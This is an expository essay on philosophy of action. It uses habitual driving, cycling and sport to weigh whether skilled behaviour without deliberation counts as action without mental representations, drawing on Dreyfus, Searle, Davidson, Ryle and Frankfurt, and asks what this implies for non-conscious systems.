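# Skilled coping and agency: whether driving and cycling without deliberation count as action, and what this implies for non-conscious systems

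## What the question is and the terms it uses

Skilled coping means responding well to a situation through practised skill, without deliberating or planning at the time. Driving a familiar route is a stock example. Suppose a commuter drives home while thinking over a disagreement at work. The commuter changes gear dozens of times, slows behind a bus and keeps adjusting the wheel to stay in lane, but on arrival can remember almost none of it. Most people would say that the commuter drove home, and that the gear changes and lane corrections were things the commuter did, not things that happened to the commuter, as a sneeze or a skid on ice might. Philosophers of action ask what makes the difference, since the commuter was thinking about something else.

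Some answer that practised habits of response, together with the road itself, are enough to explain such driving, and that the driver needs no internal representation of the road or the goal. If they are right, a creature or machine might act without representing anything. It might even act without being conscious, though that claim needs its own defence.

### Agency, representation and disposition

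Agency is the capacity to act, and the exercise of that capacity. This definition leaves open what the capacity requires, because that is in dispute. In a very wide sense, fire acts on the log it burns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the oldest English use of "agent" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from a 1471 treatise on alchemy and means a force that can act on matter. Rivers and bicycles uncontroversially have agency in that sense. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions, which are roughly the things an agent does on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces this sense back to Aristotle and Hume. Cognitive scientists often want a sense somewhere between the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines action as purposive behaviour aimed at some change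 in the world, and its examples of routine action include driving from home to work.

Deliberation is weighing considerations or options before or while acting. A commuter deliberates when they pause at the car-park exit to choose between the ring road and the town centre, but not when they slow down for a bus ten minutes later.

A mental representation is an internal state that is about something, can stand in for it when it is absent, and can guide behaviour. Markus Schlosser uses a minimal account of this kind in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, and admits that it is not a strict definition, because "about" needs explaining as much as "representation" does. Representations can be belief-like, concerning how the world is, or desire-like, concerning how it is to be. Suppose the commuter remembers that a bridge has closed and turns off a mile before it comes into view.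 Because the commuter cannot yet see the bridge, it is natural to think that something in the commuter stands in for it. Most of the dispute is about harder cases, such as a bend in plain sight.

A behavioural disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, many drivers tend to lift their foot from the accelerator when brake lights come on ahead. The definition doesn't specify what inside the driver sustains this disposition, which could be a set of representations. Anyone who wants to explain driving by dispositions instead of representations therefore has to show that dispositions are enough to explain it.

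### The standard theory of action

Anscombe (1957) helped set the terms of the modern debate in *Intention*, which defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that", but it does apply if the answer is "For no particular reason", since an action can be intentional without a further reason. Anscombe added that one action can have many descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under some of them and not others. The commuter will answer "To get home" when asked "Why are you taking this road?", but may well answer "Did I?" when asked "Why did you change down just then?" By Anscombe's test, the drive home is intentional, but the gear change, under that description, is not.

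Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, turned this point about descriptions into a test for agency. A person is the agent of an event if what the person did is intentional under some description. A man might empty his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee. He does not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is his action, because emptying the cup is intentional and the two are the same event. If someone else jogs his arm and the coffee spills, the spill is not his action.

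The gear change can pass Davidson's test even if it fails Anscombe's. Davidson observed that people tying their shoelaces could not describe how their fingers move, yet they know that they are moving them in just the way the task requires. The commuter likewise moves hand and foot in just the way that driving home requires, and does so intentionally. It is unclear how much such a general description can establish.

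Anscombe and Davidson thus shared what philosophers now call the standard *conception* of action. On this conception, other actions derive from intentional action, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. The standard *theory* of action adds a claim about causes, which Davidson made and Anscombe rejected. One of Davidson's examples, borrowed from the philosopher A. I. Melden, is a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn.

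1. The driver has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind. Here it is a desire to signal, though a sense of duty or a passing whim would also serve.
2. The driver believes that raising an arm is an action of that kind.
3. The attitude and the belief together, which Davidson called the primary reason, show what there was to be said for raising the arm from the driver's point of view.
4. The attitude and the belief cause the arm to go up.
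5. They cause it in the right way.

Davidson argued for step 4 on the grounds that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The driver, for example, might also want to wave to a friend on the pavement. Either desire would make sense of the raised arm. If the driver raised it to signal and not to wave, something must make that true, and the only thing Davidson could find was that the desire to signal caused the arm to rise.

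Step 5 is there because of cases like Davidson's climber. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for mental states to cause a movement. Others have tried since, for instance by requiring the mental state to keep guiding the movement throughout, as described in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry. Later versions of the theory also make intentions central, because a person can go for months wanting clean teeth and believing that a dentist would provide them, yet never visit one. In its general form, the standard theory holds that a movement is an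 intentional action when beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way.

The absent-minded commuter's lack of deliberation is not enough to make the case a counterexample to the standard theory. Davidson said that people do not reason every time they act intentionally. A cook who adds sage to improve a stew need only have attitudes from which the cook *could* have reasoned that adding sage was desirable, given awareness of those attitudes and enough time. Anscombe, for different reasons, also denied that an account of someone's practical reasoning describes what goes on in their mind. A defender of the standard theory can therefore agree that the commuter never thought about the gears. The case threatens the theory only if no belief, desire or intention lies behind the gear change. Since philosophers usually take these states to be representations, the dispute is over whether representations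 guide the driving, consciously or not.

### Four properties that come apart

People who describe habitual driving tend to conflate four claims about the driver's movements: that they were not deliberated, not attended to, not guided by representations, and not conscious. None of these claims implies the others.

Behaviour without deliberation can still involve attention and desire. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, and retreats to lie in the sun and watch. O'Brien stipulates that the cat cannot compare options or decide between them, but it still wants the pigeon, fears the dog and watches both closely.

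A lack of attention does not show a lack of representations either. In Schlosser's example of a guitar chord, a beginner attends to each finger, while a practised player forms the chord intending only to play the tune. Many movement scientists explain the difference by a motor schema, an acquired internal structure below the level of conscious thought that specifies and guides a type of movement, and they take the schema to represent the movement's goal. If they are right, a representation guides the practised player's fingers without the player attending to it. Conversely, a nervous learner on a bicycle may stare at the white line and think of nothing else, and it remains an open question whether the learner needs an internal representation of a line in full view.

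"Not conscious" is the most ambiguous of the four terms, because it can describe a movement or a whole system. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry mentions the idle, unnoticed finger movements by which someone lets go of a sweet wrapper. These movements have a goal, and the person making them is wide awake but unaware of them. The psychologist John Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that people primed with the goal of doing a task accurately pursued that goal unknowingly. Some later attempts to replicate the finding have failed. Even if it holds, it concerns an unnoticed goal in a conscious person, whereas a non-conscious system has no subjective experience at all. Whether a given machine is such a system is a separate question.

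Consciousness and representation can also occur without each other. A person whose knee jerks under a doctor's hammer feels the kick, though no belief or desire guides it. A satellite navigation unit stores a map of roads that are out of sight, compares several routes and selects one. Few people think the unit has experiences, but its map clearly represents those roads, and its comparison of routes at least resembles deliberation.

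### The argument from skilled coping

With these terms in place, the argument that runs from driving and cycling to non-conscious agents has the following skeleton.

1. In driving, cycling and much else, people respond to their situation through practised skill, without deliberating or planning at the time.
2. These performances are actions. They are exercises of agency and not mere happenings.
3. The best explanation of them appeals to behavioural dispositions and direct guidance by features of the situation, and to no mental representations.
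4. If the best explanation of an action appeals to no mental representations, the action does not require any.
5. So agency does not require mental representations.
6. Nothing else that agency requires depends on consciousness.
7. So a system without consciousness could have agency.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best-known source for the opening premises, which he based on descriptions of what skilled performance is like for the performer. The main support for premise 3 is the economy argument, that we should prefer explanations of skill without representations because explanations that use them are needlessly complicated and clumsy.

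Premises 4 and 6 connect steps in the argument and are easy to miss. Premise 4 is open to question because a good explanation can leave out something necessary. For example, a mechanic may explain why a car stopped by citing only the brakes, although the car could not have stopped without friction from the road. The argument relies even more on premise 6, because every driver and cyclist in the examples is conscious, so the examples alone cannot show that agency is possible without consciousness. A critic could accept that agency needs no representations and still insist that it needs feeling or a point of view.

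The conclusion about non-conscious systems could be true even if the argument for it fails. If agency does require representations, a non-conscious system might still have some, as the navigation unit suggests. On Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view, we can credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. The matter is far less clear for realists, who also require the right internal states.

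Opponents of representations also make three claims of different strengths. The weakest is that some non-human agents have no mental representations. The most common examples are bacteria, which are said to have minimal agency, meaning that they regulate their exchange with their surroundings in a self-maintaining, goal-directed way without representing their goals. A defender of the standard theory can accept this claim with little difficulty by treating the theory as an account of intentional agency, one kind of agency among several.

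A bolder claim is that much *human* action, such as driving and cycling, needs no representations. People who go no further than this usually accept that higher kinds of thought and action do need them. The boldest claim is that no action needs any. Schlosser reads it as a rule of method, to look for explanations without representations in every case, and distinguishes it from the denial that representations exist. Its defenders have to explain how someone can book a holiday for next summer and then save up for it. Such tasks are called representation-hungry because what guides the behaviour is absent or abstract, which makes the behaviour hard to explain without representations.

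Step 5 does not depend on the boldest claim. A single clear case of action without representations would establish it, even if other actions, such as planning a holiday, involve many representations. Bacteria might supply that case, but only for readers who already accept that what bacteria do is literally action. The commuter's driving is a more persuasive example of action, but a less clear example of action without representations. The lane corrections serve a journey that the commuter meant to make, so an intention may lie behind them even if no representation guides the hands.

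Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Drivers' and athletes' reports about their own performance support the premise that they do not deliberate. These reports are much weaker support for the premise that no representations guide them, since people cannot report on processes they are unaware of. Studies of attention provide a check on the reports, because a commuter who remembers nothing of the drive may have attended to the road and then forgotten it. Whether such performances are actions is partly a conceptual question. Judges have also had to decide whether people who were asleep, in a trance or low on blood sugar were driving in the legal sense. Their rulings are evidence of how careful people distinguish action from mere movement when they have to decide, though the law makes the distinction for its own purposes.

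Premise 3 is the most open to measurement. A mathematical model of a bicycle can show what kind of control would be enough to keep it upright, but not what riders actually do. Experiments that hide the road from drivers give more direct evidence, because sensible steering with nothing in view is hard to attribute to direct guidance by the situation. Researchers can also inspect machines that drive or ride to check whether anything inside them represents the road. If such a machine is not conscious, inspecting it can also provide evidence about what non-conscious systems might be able to do. But inspection cannot settle whether the machine's steering is an action, which depends on premise 6 and on what agency requires.

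## What drivers and other skilled people report about acting without thinking

Hubert Dreyfus took his evidence from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the first-person point of view. He drew mainly on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) treats the body's practised dealings with its surroundings as more basic than thought. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) claimed that we can describe and explain both learning a skill and using it without appealing to representations in the mind or brain.

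Dreyfus thought philosophers had been studying the wrong cases. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, compares them to someone who tries to learn how a working engine runs by lifting the bonnet of a car that has broken down. People deliberate mainly when something has gone wrong or is new to them, so a theory that starts from deliberation risks treating those situations as the normal case.

### Learning to drive in five stages

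Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages that adults go through when learning a skill from an instructor. Dreyfus admitted that people learn many skills by imitation or trial and error, but thought instruction made the changes from stage to stage easier to see.

A *novice* driver learns rules about features that anyone can recognise without driving experience. One such rule is to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. Following it mechanically makes for poor driving because, as Dreyfus points out in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, the car stalls if the driver changes up too soon on a hill or with a heavy load.

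An *advanced beginner* has met enough real situations to notice things that the rules leave out. This driver shifts up when the engine sounds like it's racing and down when it sounds like it's straining. No list of features captures these sounds, so the learner needs examples. Dreyfus, in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, added that the learner begins to tell a drunk or distracted driver from one who is impatient but alert.

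A driver at the stage of *competence* notices more features of a situation than anyone could weigh, and copes by choosing a plan that determines which ones matter. When leaving a motorway on a curved slip road, the driver considers the speed, the road surface and the need to hurry. If the car seems to be going too fast, the driver has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator, release it completely or brake. The driver is relieved to get round safely, or shaken if the car starts to skid. Dreyfus thought that learners needed this emotional involvement to progress, because it strengthens responses that work and inhibits those that do not.

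A *proficient* driver who approaches a bend on a wet day feels at once that the car is going dangerously fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off. This takes less time than it takes a *competent* driver, who must also work out whether the speed is excessive. An *expert* leaving by a slip road makes neither decision. The driver's foot lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount, generally without the driver being aware of it.

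Expert drivers make finer distinctions between situations than proficient drivers do. They recognize many kinds of bend that once seemed alike to them, and respond to each kind differently. Dreyfus cited an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position, and guessed that a driver can distinguish a similar number of situations on the road.

The brothers also ran a small experiment in which they asked Julio Kaplan, a former international junior chess champion, to add numbers that arrived at about one a second while he played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus reported that Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests that a player can keep playing well while consciously occupied with something else, much as the commuter drives while going over a disagreement at work. But the experiment tested only one player,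 and representations that Kaplan was not attending to could still have guided his play.

Dreyfus described the stages but offered no measurements of learner drivers to support them. He relied on readers to recognise their own experience, and many will. He concluded that skilled action requires no mental representations, because the expert uses neither rules nor remembered cases. This does not follow, since rules and remembered cases are only two kinds of representation. A driver could forget the speedometer rule and still have an internal state that represents the bend and guides the foot.

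### How a situation draws out a response

Dreyfus argued that practice changes how the world looks to the driver. An expert sees a wet bend as too tight for the present speed, and seeing it that way includes a pull towards slowing down. *Solicitation* is the term for this experience of a situation as calling for a response. When a response turns out badly, the learner comes to notice finer differences between situations, and these solicit finer responses. Merleau-Ponty called this loop between a skilled body and its world the *intentional arc*. On this view, past experience shapes what the driver sees and is disposed to do, so the driver doesn't need to consult stored rules or memories.

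Dreyfus contrasted this account with that of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who explained the effects of past experience by association. According to Husserl, we expect an object to have a far side like the near one because it reminds us of similar objects. Merleau-Ponty objected that any two experiences are similar in many ways, so the present one cannot call up the relevant memory unless we have already recognised what we are looking at. This is a serious objection to theories in which people match what they see to stored experiences, but it has less force against theories that rely on other sorts of internal state. Dreyfus suggested that simulated neural networks could model this kind of learning, because they adjust their internal connections during training instead of storing individual cases.

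The intentional arc explains how a driver acquires a response, but not what guides the movement while it is under way. Dreyfus explained this guidance with Merleau-Ponty's idea of *maximal grip*, the tendency of people and higher animals to move towards the best available hold on their situation. Visitors to an art gallery step back from a painting, or closer to it, until they can take in both the whole and its parts, without working out the distance. Similarly, a driver who has come too close to a lorry may feel uneasy and drop back until the unease fades, without thinking of a distance in metres. Dreyfus's own example was an expert tennis stroke. The player feels the arm go up and the racket move to the right angle, in a way that relieves a tension in the whole scene of court, opponent and ball. The player can sense whether the stroke is getting closer to the optimum, but could not say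 in advance what the optimum is.

It is hard to see how a tennis player could be guided to a target that nothing in the player represents. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher doesn't need to know where the object is, but the person calling out the clues does. Merleau-Ponty offered the analogy of a soap bubble. The film starts out misshapen, and as each bit of it responds to local forces, the whole becomes a sphere, though nothing in the film represents a sphere.

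Dreyfus added a possible mechanism from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. Freeman modelled the learning brain as an energy landscape, in which activity tends to settle into valleys shaped by earlier successes and failures. The slope at each point determines which way is down, so brain activity could move towards a good result even though nothing at that point specifies where the bottom of the valley is.

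The bubble example shows that a process can reliably reach an end state without representing it, but not that driving is such a process. Bubbles and rivers do not act, so the analogy also leaves out whatever makes the tennis stroke an action. In a note, Dreyfus admitted that treating all skilled coping as the relief of tension is an oversimplification, since conversation does not seem to fit. He also allowed that one could call Freeman's valleys representations in a "very weak sense", because they incorporate past experience and lead to suitable action.

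### Whether skilled people experience an intention

If the situation draws the movement out of the driver, it may seem that the driver is not acting at all. Dreyfus therefore gave two conditions under which people "in flow", or fully absorbed in an activity, experience their movements as actions:

1. They are in control of the movements, in the sense that they can stop if they will to do so.
2. The whole that they form with their situation causes the movements, so that they experience the situation as drawing the appropriate action out of them.

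The condition about control distinguishes the expert's braking from a movement that a surgeon causes by stimulating the patient's brain with an electrode. The driver lets the bend guide the foot but could resist, whereas the patient could not. Dreyfus concluded that a person can feel passive and still be the agent. As Dreyfus stated them, the two conditions concern how a movement seems to the person making it, although he sometimes wrote as if they also settled whether the movement *is* an action. They therefore cannot apply to a system that experiences nothing, and anyone who wants to extend his account to non-conscious systems needs other conditions.

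Dreyfus's main opponent here was John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley. Searle held that every action involves an *intention-in-action*, a mental state that represents what the agent is trying to do and causes the bodily movement. Its conditions of satisfaction are the conditions under which the attempt succeeds. For Searle, the intention-in-action distinguishes raising an arm from having an electrode raise it. Dreyfus accepted this analysis of deliberate action but denied that it fits skilled coping.

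Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, separate several claims in Searle's theory. Some are about experience, namely that agents experience themselves as causing their movements and that they know what they are doing without having to observe it. Dreyfus's descriptions give good reason to doubt these claims. Few drivers notice any experience of causing their gear changes, and people often realise only afterwards that they made the right turns on a familiar route. The basketball player Larry Bird said that he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment or so later.

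Searle also claimed that the agent is in a mental state that represents the goal, and that this state causes the movement. These claims are the core of the standard theory of action, and a description of experience can't easily show whether they are true. Gehrman and Schwenkler suggest that Dreyfus was mainly offering an alternative at least as plausible as the standard theory. His evidence fits that aim better than the more ambitious one of refuting the theory.

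Searle (2005), in *The Phenomenological Illusion*, replied that Dreyfus had confused how an action feels with how it is structured. Walking to a door without thinking about it feels different from concentrating on the walk, but in Searle's view both succeed only if the person's intention causes the movements, and the same is true of driving a car. Good skiers may feel that their skis are part of their bodies, even though skis have no nerve endings. The "phenomenological illusion" is the assumption that whatever we do not experience does not exist.

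Dreyfus argued that a tennis stroke has "conditions of improvement" instead of conditions of satisfaction, because the player can sense the stroke improving without representing what would count as success. Searle answered that a player can succeed or fail at improving, so conditions of improvement are a kind of condition of satisfaction. He added that anything that sets conditions of satisfaction is a representation. This definition is so broad that skilled driving involves representations almost automatically, but it doesn't follow that the driver has an internal state that could stand in for the bend when it is out of sight.

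According to White, Searle also replied that a tennis player who intends to win the point needs no separate intention for the angle of the racket. In the same way, the commuter's intention to get home might cover the gear change. Dreyfus granted that the action is intentional at this general level, but objected that the broad intention doesn't account for the specific things the expert does, such as hitting a sharply angled backhand when other shots might also have won the point. That detail does need an explanation. It could be a set of dispositions, but it could also be representations that the player never notices.

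### Schneider's nose and Webber's reply

Dreyfus drew some of his evidence from the case of Johann Schneider, a 23-year-old German soldier who suffered a brain injury when fragments of an exploding mine struck the back of his head in June 1915. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb studied him at length, and Merleau-Ponty later relied on their findings. Schneider could grasp his nose when asked but could not point to it, and he could scratch a mosquito bite but not draw a circle in the air. Merleau-Ponty asked how a man could know where his nose was in order to grasp it but not in order to point to it. Dreyfus answered that no representation guided the grasping, because if Schneider had represented the location of his nose, he could have used that representation to point. Webber (2002) sets out and criticises this argument in *Doing without representation*.

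Schneider's case is weak evidence about healthy drivers. A commission re-examined it more than twenty years later and suggested that he had probably feigned or exaggerated his symptoms to get veterans' compensation. Marotta and Behrmann (2004) acknowledge doubts about the original investigations in *Patient Schn* and propose reclassifying the case. Philosophers also disagree about whether Schneider's grasping was ordinary skilled movement that survived the injury or something different.

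Webber argued that the case would not support Dreyfus's conclusion even if the findings were sound, because there is more than one kind of representation. A person can draw inferences from a *conceptual* representation, such as the belief that cats are tame, and can put it into words. A *nonconceptual* representation also specifies a possible state of affairs, and may specify it as a goal, but it has no inferential relations to the person's other representations and the person cannot put it into words.

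If Schneider had represented the location of his nose conceptually, he could have used the same concept both to grasp his nose and to point to it. But he might have had a nonconceptual representation of the grasping movement and none of the pointing movement, in which case the representation he had would not have helped him point.

Dreyfus gave the example of expert tennis players, who cannot say how they should turn the racket. He also described people in a New York lift, who shuffle until they feel comfortable but cannot say what distance they keep from one another, or that the comfortable distance would be different in Addis Ababa. He took this inability as a sign that nothing represents the angle or the distance. Webber replied that we should expect the same inability if the representation is nonconceptual.

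Dreyfus also argued that the feel of a stroke cannot be a measure of success at a represented goal. A shot can feel right even if something beyond the player's control keeps the ball from going over the net, and it can feel awkward even if the ball goes over. The feeling also comes in degrees, while getting the ball over the net is all or nothing. Webber replied that the brain might represent both the movement and its outcome, in which case the player can achieve one without the other. Webber also replied that a representation might specify an ideal movement, which real strokes approach more or less closely.

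Webber thought the same reply applied to the neural models. These models explain how a player could return a ball without calculating from beliefs about its speed and path. But the trained network, or Freeman's landscape, might specify the appropriate movement, in which case it would be a nonconceptual representation of that movement.

Webber deliberately left the matter open. He showed that nonconceptual representations could guide a skilled movement, but not that they do. They are also hard to detect, because we can't confirm that someone has one by asking them. A defender of Dreyfus can fairly ask what the word "representation" adds if the state merely turns the sight of a ball into a swing. The word would add more if the same state also guided behaviour when the ball, or the road, was out of sight.

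### Experts who attend and think

Some philosophers deny that skilled people act with as little thought as Dreyfus believed. Barbara Montero argues that experts often think about what they are doing, and that thinking need not spoil their performance. Fridland's *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger* quotes Montero's description of experts as people who have spent about ten years on deliberate practice, working on what they find difficult and analysing their successes and failures, and who continue to practise. Fridland adds that it would be backwards to regard a novice's movements as more intelligent than an expert's. She thinks an automatic movement can still be flexible and responsive to the performer's goals.

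At a conference, Dreyfus faced the objection that racing skiers examine the snow, deliberately adjust their posture and change tactics on the way down. He replied that skiers who monitor themselves in this way have stopped performing as experts. This reply is unsatisfying because, if it is true by definition, no thoughtful expert could ever be a counterexample. But Dreyfus also stretched the word "expert" to cover people with limited technique. White notes that, for him, a tennis player who only chops at the ball and never learns a forehand can count as an expert, provided she keeps responding fluently.

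Montero contrasts deliberate practice with activities that people merely repeat, such as driving to the office. By her standard, most commuters are not expert drivers, so evidence that champions think about their technique doesn't show that commuters think about changing gear.

Ordinary driving creates a different problem for Dreyfus, because he described skilled coping as absorbed but counted habitual drives to the office as examples of it. Gehrman and Schwenkler try to separate absorbed driving from driving on autopilot by imagining the same person on two mornings. On Monday the driver is rested, watches the road and changes gear smoothly. On Tuesday the driver is tired and arguing with a spouse by voice-text, grinds the gears, brakes hard at a red light and remembers an appointment across town only after arriving at work. Gehrman and Schwenkler count only Monday's drive as expert intentional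 action in Dreyfus's sense.

A commuter who drives home smoothly while brooding over a disagreement is driving well without being absorbed in the task. If skilled coping requires absorption, this most familiar example of driving without thinking may not count as skilled coping. If skilled coping does not require absorption, then absorption cannot be what distinguishes skilled action from autopilot.

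Some philosophers accept that skilled people attend closely to what they are doing but deny that they need representations to do it. These philosophers draw on ecological psychology, the tradition James Gibson founded, which holds that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. On this view, habits provide a repertoire of movements, and conscious attention to the surroundings keeps those habits flexible. The commuter might change gear by habit but brake in time because they noticed the bus pulling out. If this is right, much of the evidence that experts pay attention is compatible with skill without representations. But because the view holds that conscious attention helps keep skilled behaviour intelligent, it gives little support to the further claim that a system without consciousness could act, unless some non-conscious form of attention could do the same job.

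### What people can tell about their own actions

Practised drivers' reports support the claim that they do not deliberate, and are also evidence against some theories of representation. *Representation and deliberate action*, a paper on Dreyfus's use of Merleau-Ponty, points out that the nature of a representation depends on the level at which a theory places it. If the representation were conscious, drivers would be aware of something between them and the road, and they do not report this. But a representation in the brain, below the level of awareness, would not change the experience of driving.

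The philosopher Sean Kelly, whom Gehrman and Schwenkler quote, noted that a child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the child looks. Similarly, he argued, people who pay attention to their typing may find an intention to type each letter, but they should not assume that the intention was there when they weren't paying attention. That is a fair criticism of Searle, but it also limits what Dreyfus can claim, because finding an intention when paying attention does not show that it was absent before. Drivers cannot examine their absorbed driving without interrupting the absorption, so they have to rely on memory, which can fail.

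Skilled people can be wrong about how they perform their skills. Dreyfus gives the example of instructor pilots who taught trainees to scan their instruments in a fixed order and believed that they still used that order themselves. When Air Force psychologists studied the instructors' eye movements during simulated flight, the movements varied from one situation to another and did not seem to follow any rule. Dreyfus concluded that the instructors could not have had the goal of scanning as they did, since they had no idea that they were doing it.

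The example is good evidence that experts can stop using the rules they learned and not notice. It is also a reason to be careful with experts' other reports. According to White, Dreyfus himself held that experts who have to give reasons for an action rationalise it afterwards by recalling principles they once followed. If sincere, experienced pilots can report a rule they no longer use, drivers can also fail to report a representation they do use.

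## Arguments about what makes unplanned movement an action

Even if drivers' reports are accurate and nobody deliberates about changing gear, it is still unclear whether changing gear is an action. The question is partly causal, about what in the driver produced the movement, and partly conceptual, about what makes a movement something the driver did. The standard theory of action answers both parts together, because it holds that a movement's mental causes determine whether it is an intentional action. Other philosophers think that whether a movement counts as the driver's action depends instead on the driver's power over it or on the habits behind it.

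Three cases help to tell these answers apart:

- A stone hits the windscreen and the driver blinks.
- On a Sunday, the driver sets out to visit a friend, reaches the junction where the road to the office branches off to the left, and absent-mindedly takes it.
- A cyclist falls over in the road ahead, and a driver with years of practice swerves round without having time to think.

A driver may swerve, blink, or turn toward the office on a Sunday without planning to. Most people would say that the swerve is something the driver did and that the blink is not. The Sunday turn is harder to classify, since the driver turned the wheel but did not intend to go to the office.

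### Ryle's regress and Davidson's cook

It is tempting to think that the swerve was intelligent because some very fast thinking came first. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, called this kind of view the "intellectualist legend" and argued that it leads to a regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule and then applies it.
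2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly. A driver who responds to a skid by recalling the rules for parallel parking has considered a rule, but not a useful one.
3. So the driver must first consider a further rule, about which rules to consider.
4. The same is true of considering that further rule, and so on without end.

Nobody could finish such a series, so if the supposition were true, nobody would ever act intelligently. Since people do, the supposition is false.

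The regress argument applies to prior *acts* of thinking, but not to a state that guides the driver without the driver having to do anything with it first. The philosopher Jason Stanley, who thinks that knowledge of facts guides skilled action, relies on this point. Robertson and Hutto (2023) explain in *Against intellectualism about skill* that Stanley thinks such knowledge works automatically, and that stopping to reflect on it would probably get in the way. They reject his view for other reasons, but accept that some of Ryle's arguments attacked a caricature.

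Ryle himself thought that a skill is a many-sided, or "multi-track", disposition. A glass shows its brittleness mainly by breaking when struck, whereas a driver shows skill in the wet by braking earlier, steering more gently, leaving a longer gap behind the car in front, and much else. According to Felletti's *Habitual Actions and Intentionality* (2023), Ryle thought that people acquire habits by drill and exercise them without minding what they are doing, while skills call for care and vigilance. By this standard the Sunday turn comes from habit and the swerve from skill. But the contrast is about how intelligent a movement is, and an unintelligent movement can still be an action. Ryle removed one reason for doubting that the swerve is an action, but he did not supply a general test for whether a movement is an action.

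Donald Davidson avoided the regress in a different way. His cook adds sage to the stew because of a desire and a belief. These are states, not things the cook has to do beforehand, so no earlier act sets off Ryle's regress. Davidson thought that intentions could also exist without reasoning. The essay that follows *Freedom to Act* in his collection begins with someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has never decided to build it, or deliberated or reasoned about it.

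For Davidson, adding the sage is an action because the cook's attitudes caused it, whether or not the cook did any reasoning. But it is hard to tell when attitudes cause a movement. In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson pointed out that a person can want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and still do nothing, because they fail to connect the desire with the belief. If attitudes can be present without causing anything, the fact that a driver has suitable ones does not show that they caused the swerve. The driver wanted to avoid hitting anyone throughout the journey, but a practised response to obstacles might have been enough to produce the swerve.

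### Small actions inside large ones

John Searle's *Intentionality* describes a driver on the way to the office who shifts from second gear to third. The driver had not thought about the gears when forming the prior intention to drive to the office. Searle held that the gear change was still intentional, because the driver had an intention-in-action to shift gear. McDowell (2011) likewise accepts that people can act intentionally on the spur of the moment, with no prior intention. Searle added in *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a chapter of his later book *Rationality in Action* (2001), that a long action such as driving home takes repeated efforts, and that the driver could give up before the end.

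Philosophers call the gear change a *subsidiary action*, because people typically make one only as a means to something larger. A single drive contains hundreds of them. David-Hillel Ruben objected that the standard theory would need mental states for every one, and so would put too many mental states in the mind. *Habit and Intention* (Douskos 2017) sets out Randolph Clarke's 2010 reply. Someone tying their shoelaces pulls a loop to a certain length, but has no intention about that length. The intention to tie the laces sets off processes below the level of the person's own attitudes, and these processes settle the details. One intention to drive to work could cover every gear change in the same way.

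Markos Valaris objected to this reply because the intention that sets off these processes may also raise the driver's heart rate. The faster heartbeat and the exact path of the gear lever both result from the intention to drive, and neither is part of the driver's plan, yet only moving the lever is something the driver does. One difference is that the driver can guide the lever but not the heartbeat. Anyone who uses this difference to define action is explaining action by control as well as by its causes.

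### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In a 1978 paper, Harry Frankfurt made control central to his account of action. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so may never intervene. Carter explains that, for Frankfurt, the coasting is still purposive because the driver could adjust the car's movement if necessary.

On this account, behaviour is purposive when adjustments would compensate for forces that might push it off course, and when whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. If a gust pushes the car towards the verge and the driver steers back, the weather explains the push but not the steering. Purposive behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it. The widening of a driver's pupils as the light fades is purposive but not an action, because a mechanism in the eye guides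 it rather than the driver.

On this view, no attitude has to cause the movement as it happens. Guidance also differs from Hubert Dreyfus's conditions for experiencing a movement as one's own. Like the voluntary control that courts look for, it is a power the driver has whether or not the driver feels it. Agents can therefore be very simple. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action describes Frankfurt's example of a spider that directly controls its legs as it walks across a table.

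Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and instead build on the intuition that control identifies agency. This approach handles Davidson's unnerved climber well. Because the climber has lost control of his hands, a guidance theorist can deny that he let go of the rope intentionally without having to specify the right kind of causation.

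But the power to intervene cannot be enough to make a movement one's own action. A driving instructor with dual controls can correct the car at any moment while a good learner drives, yet the learner is the one driving. Something else has to make the guidance the agent's own, and intentions are an obvious candidate. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews attempts to extend Frankfurt's idea to automatic and habitual action, finds the existing versions problematic, and recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach instead.

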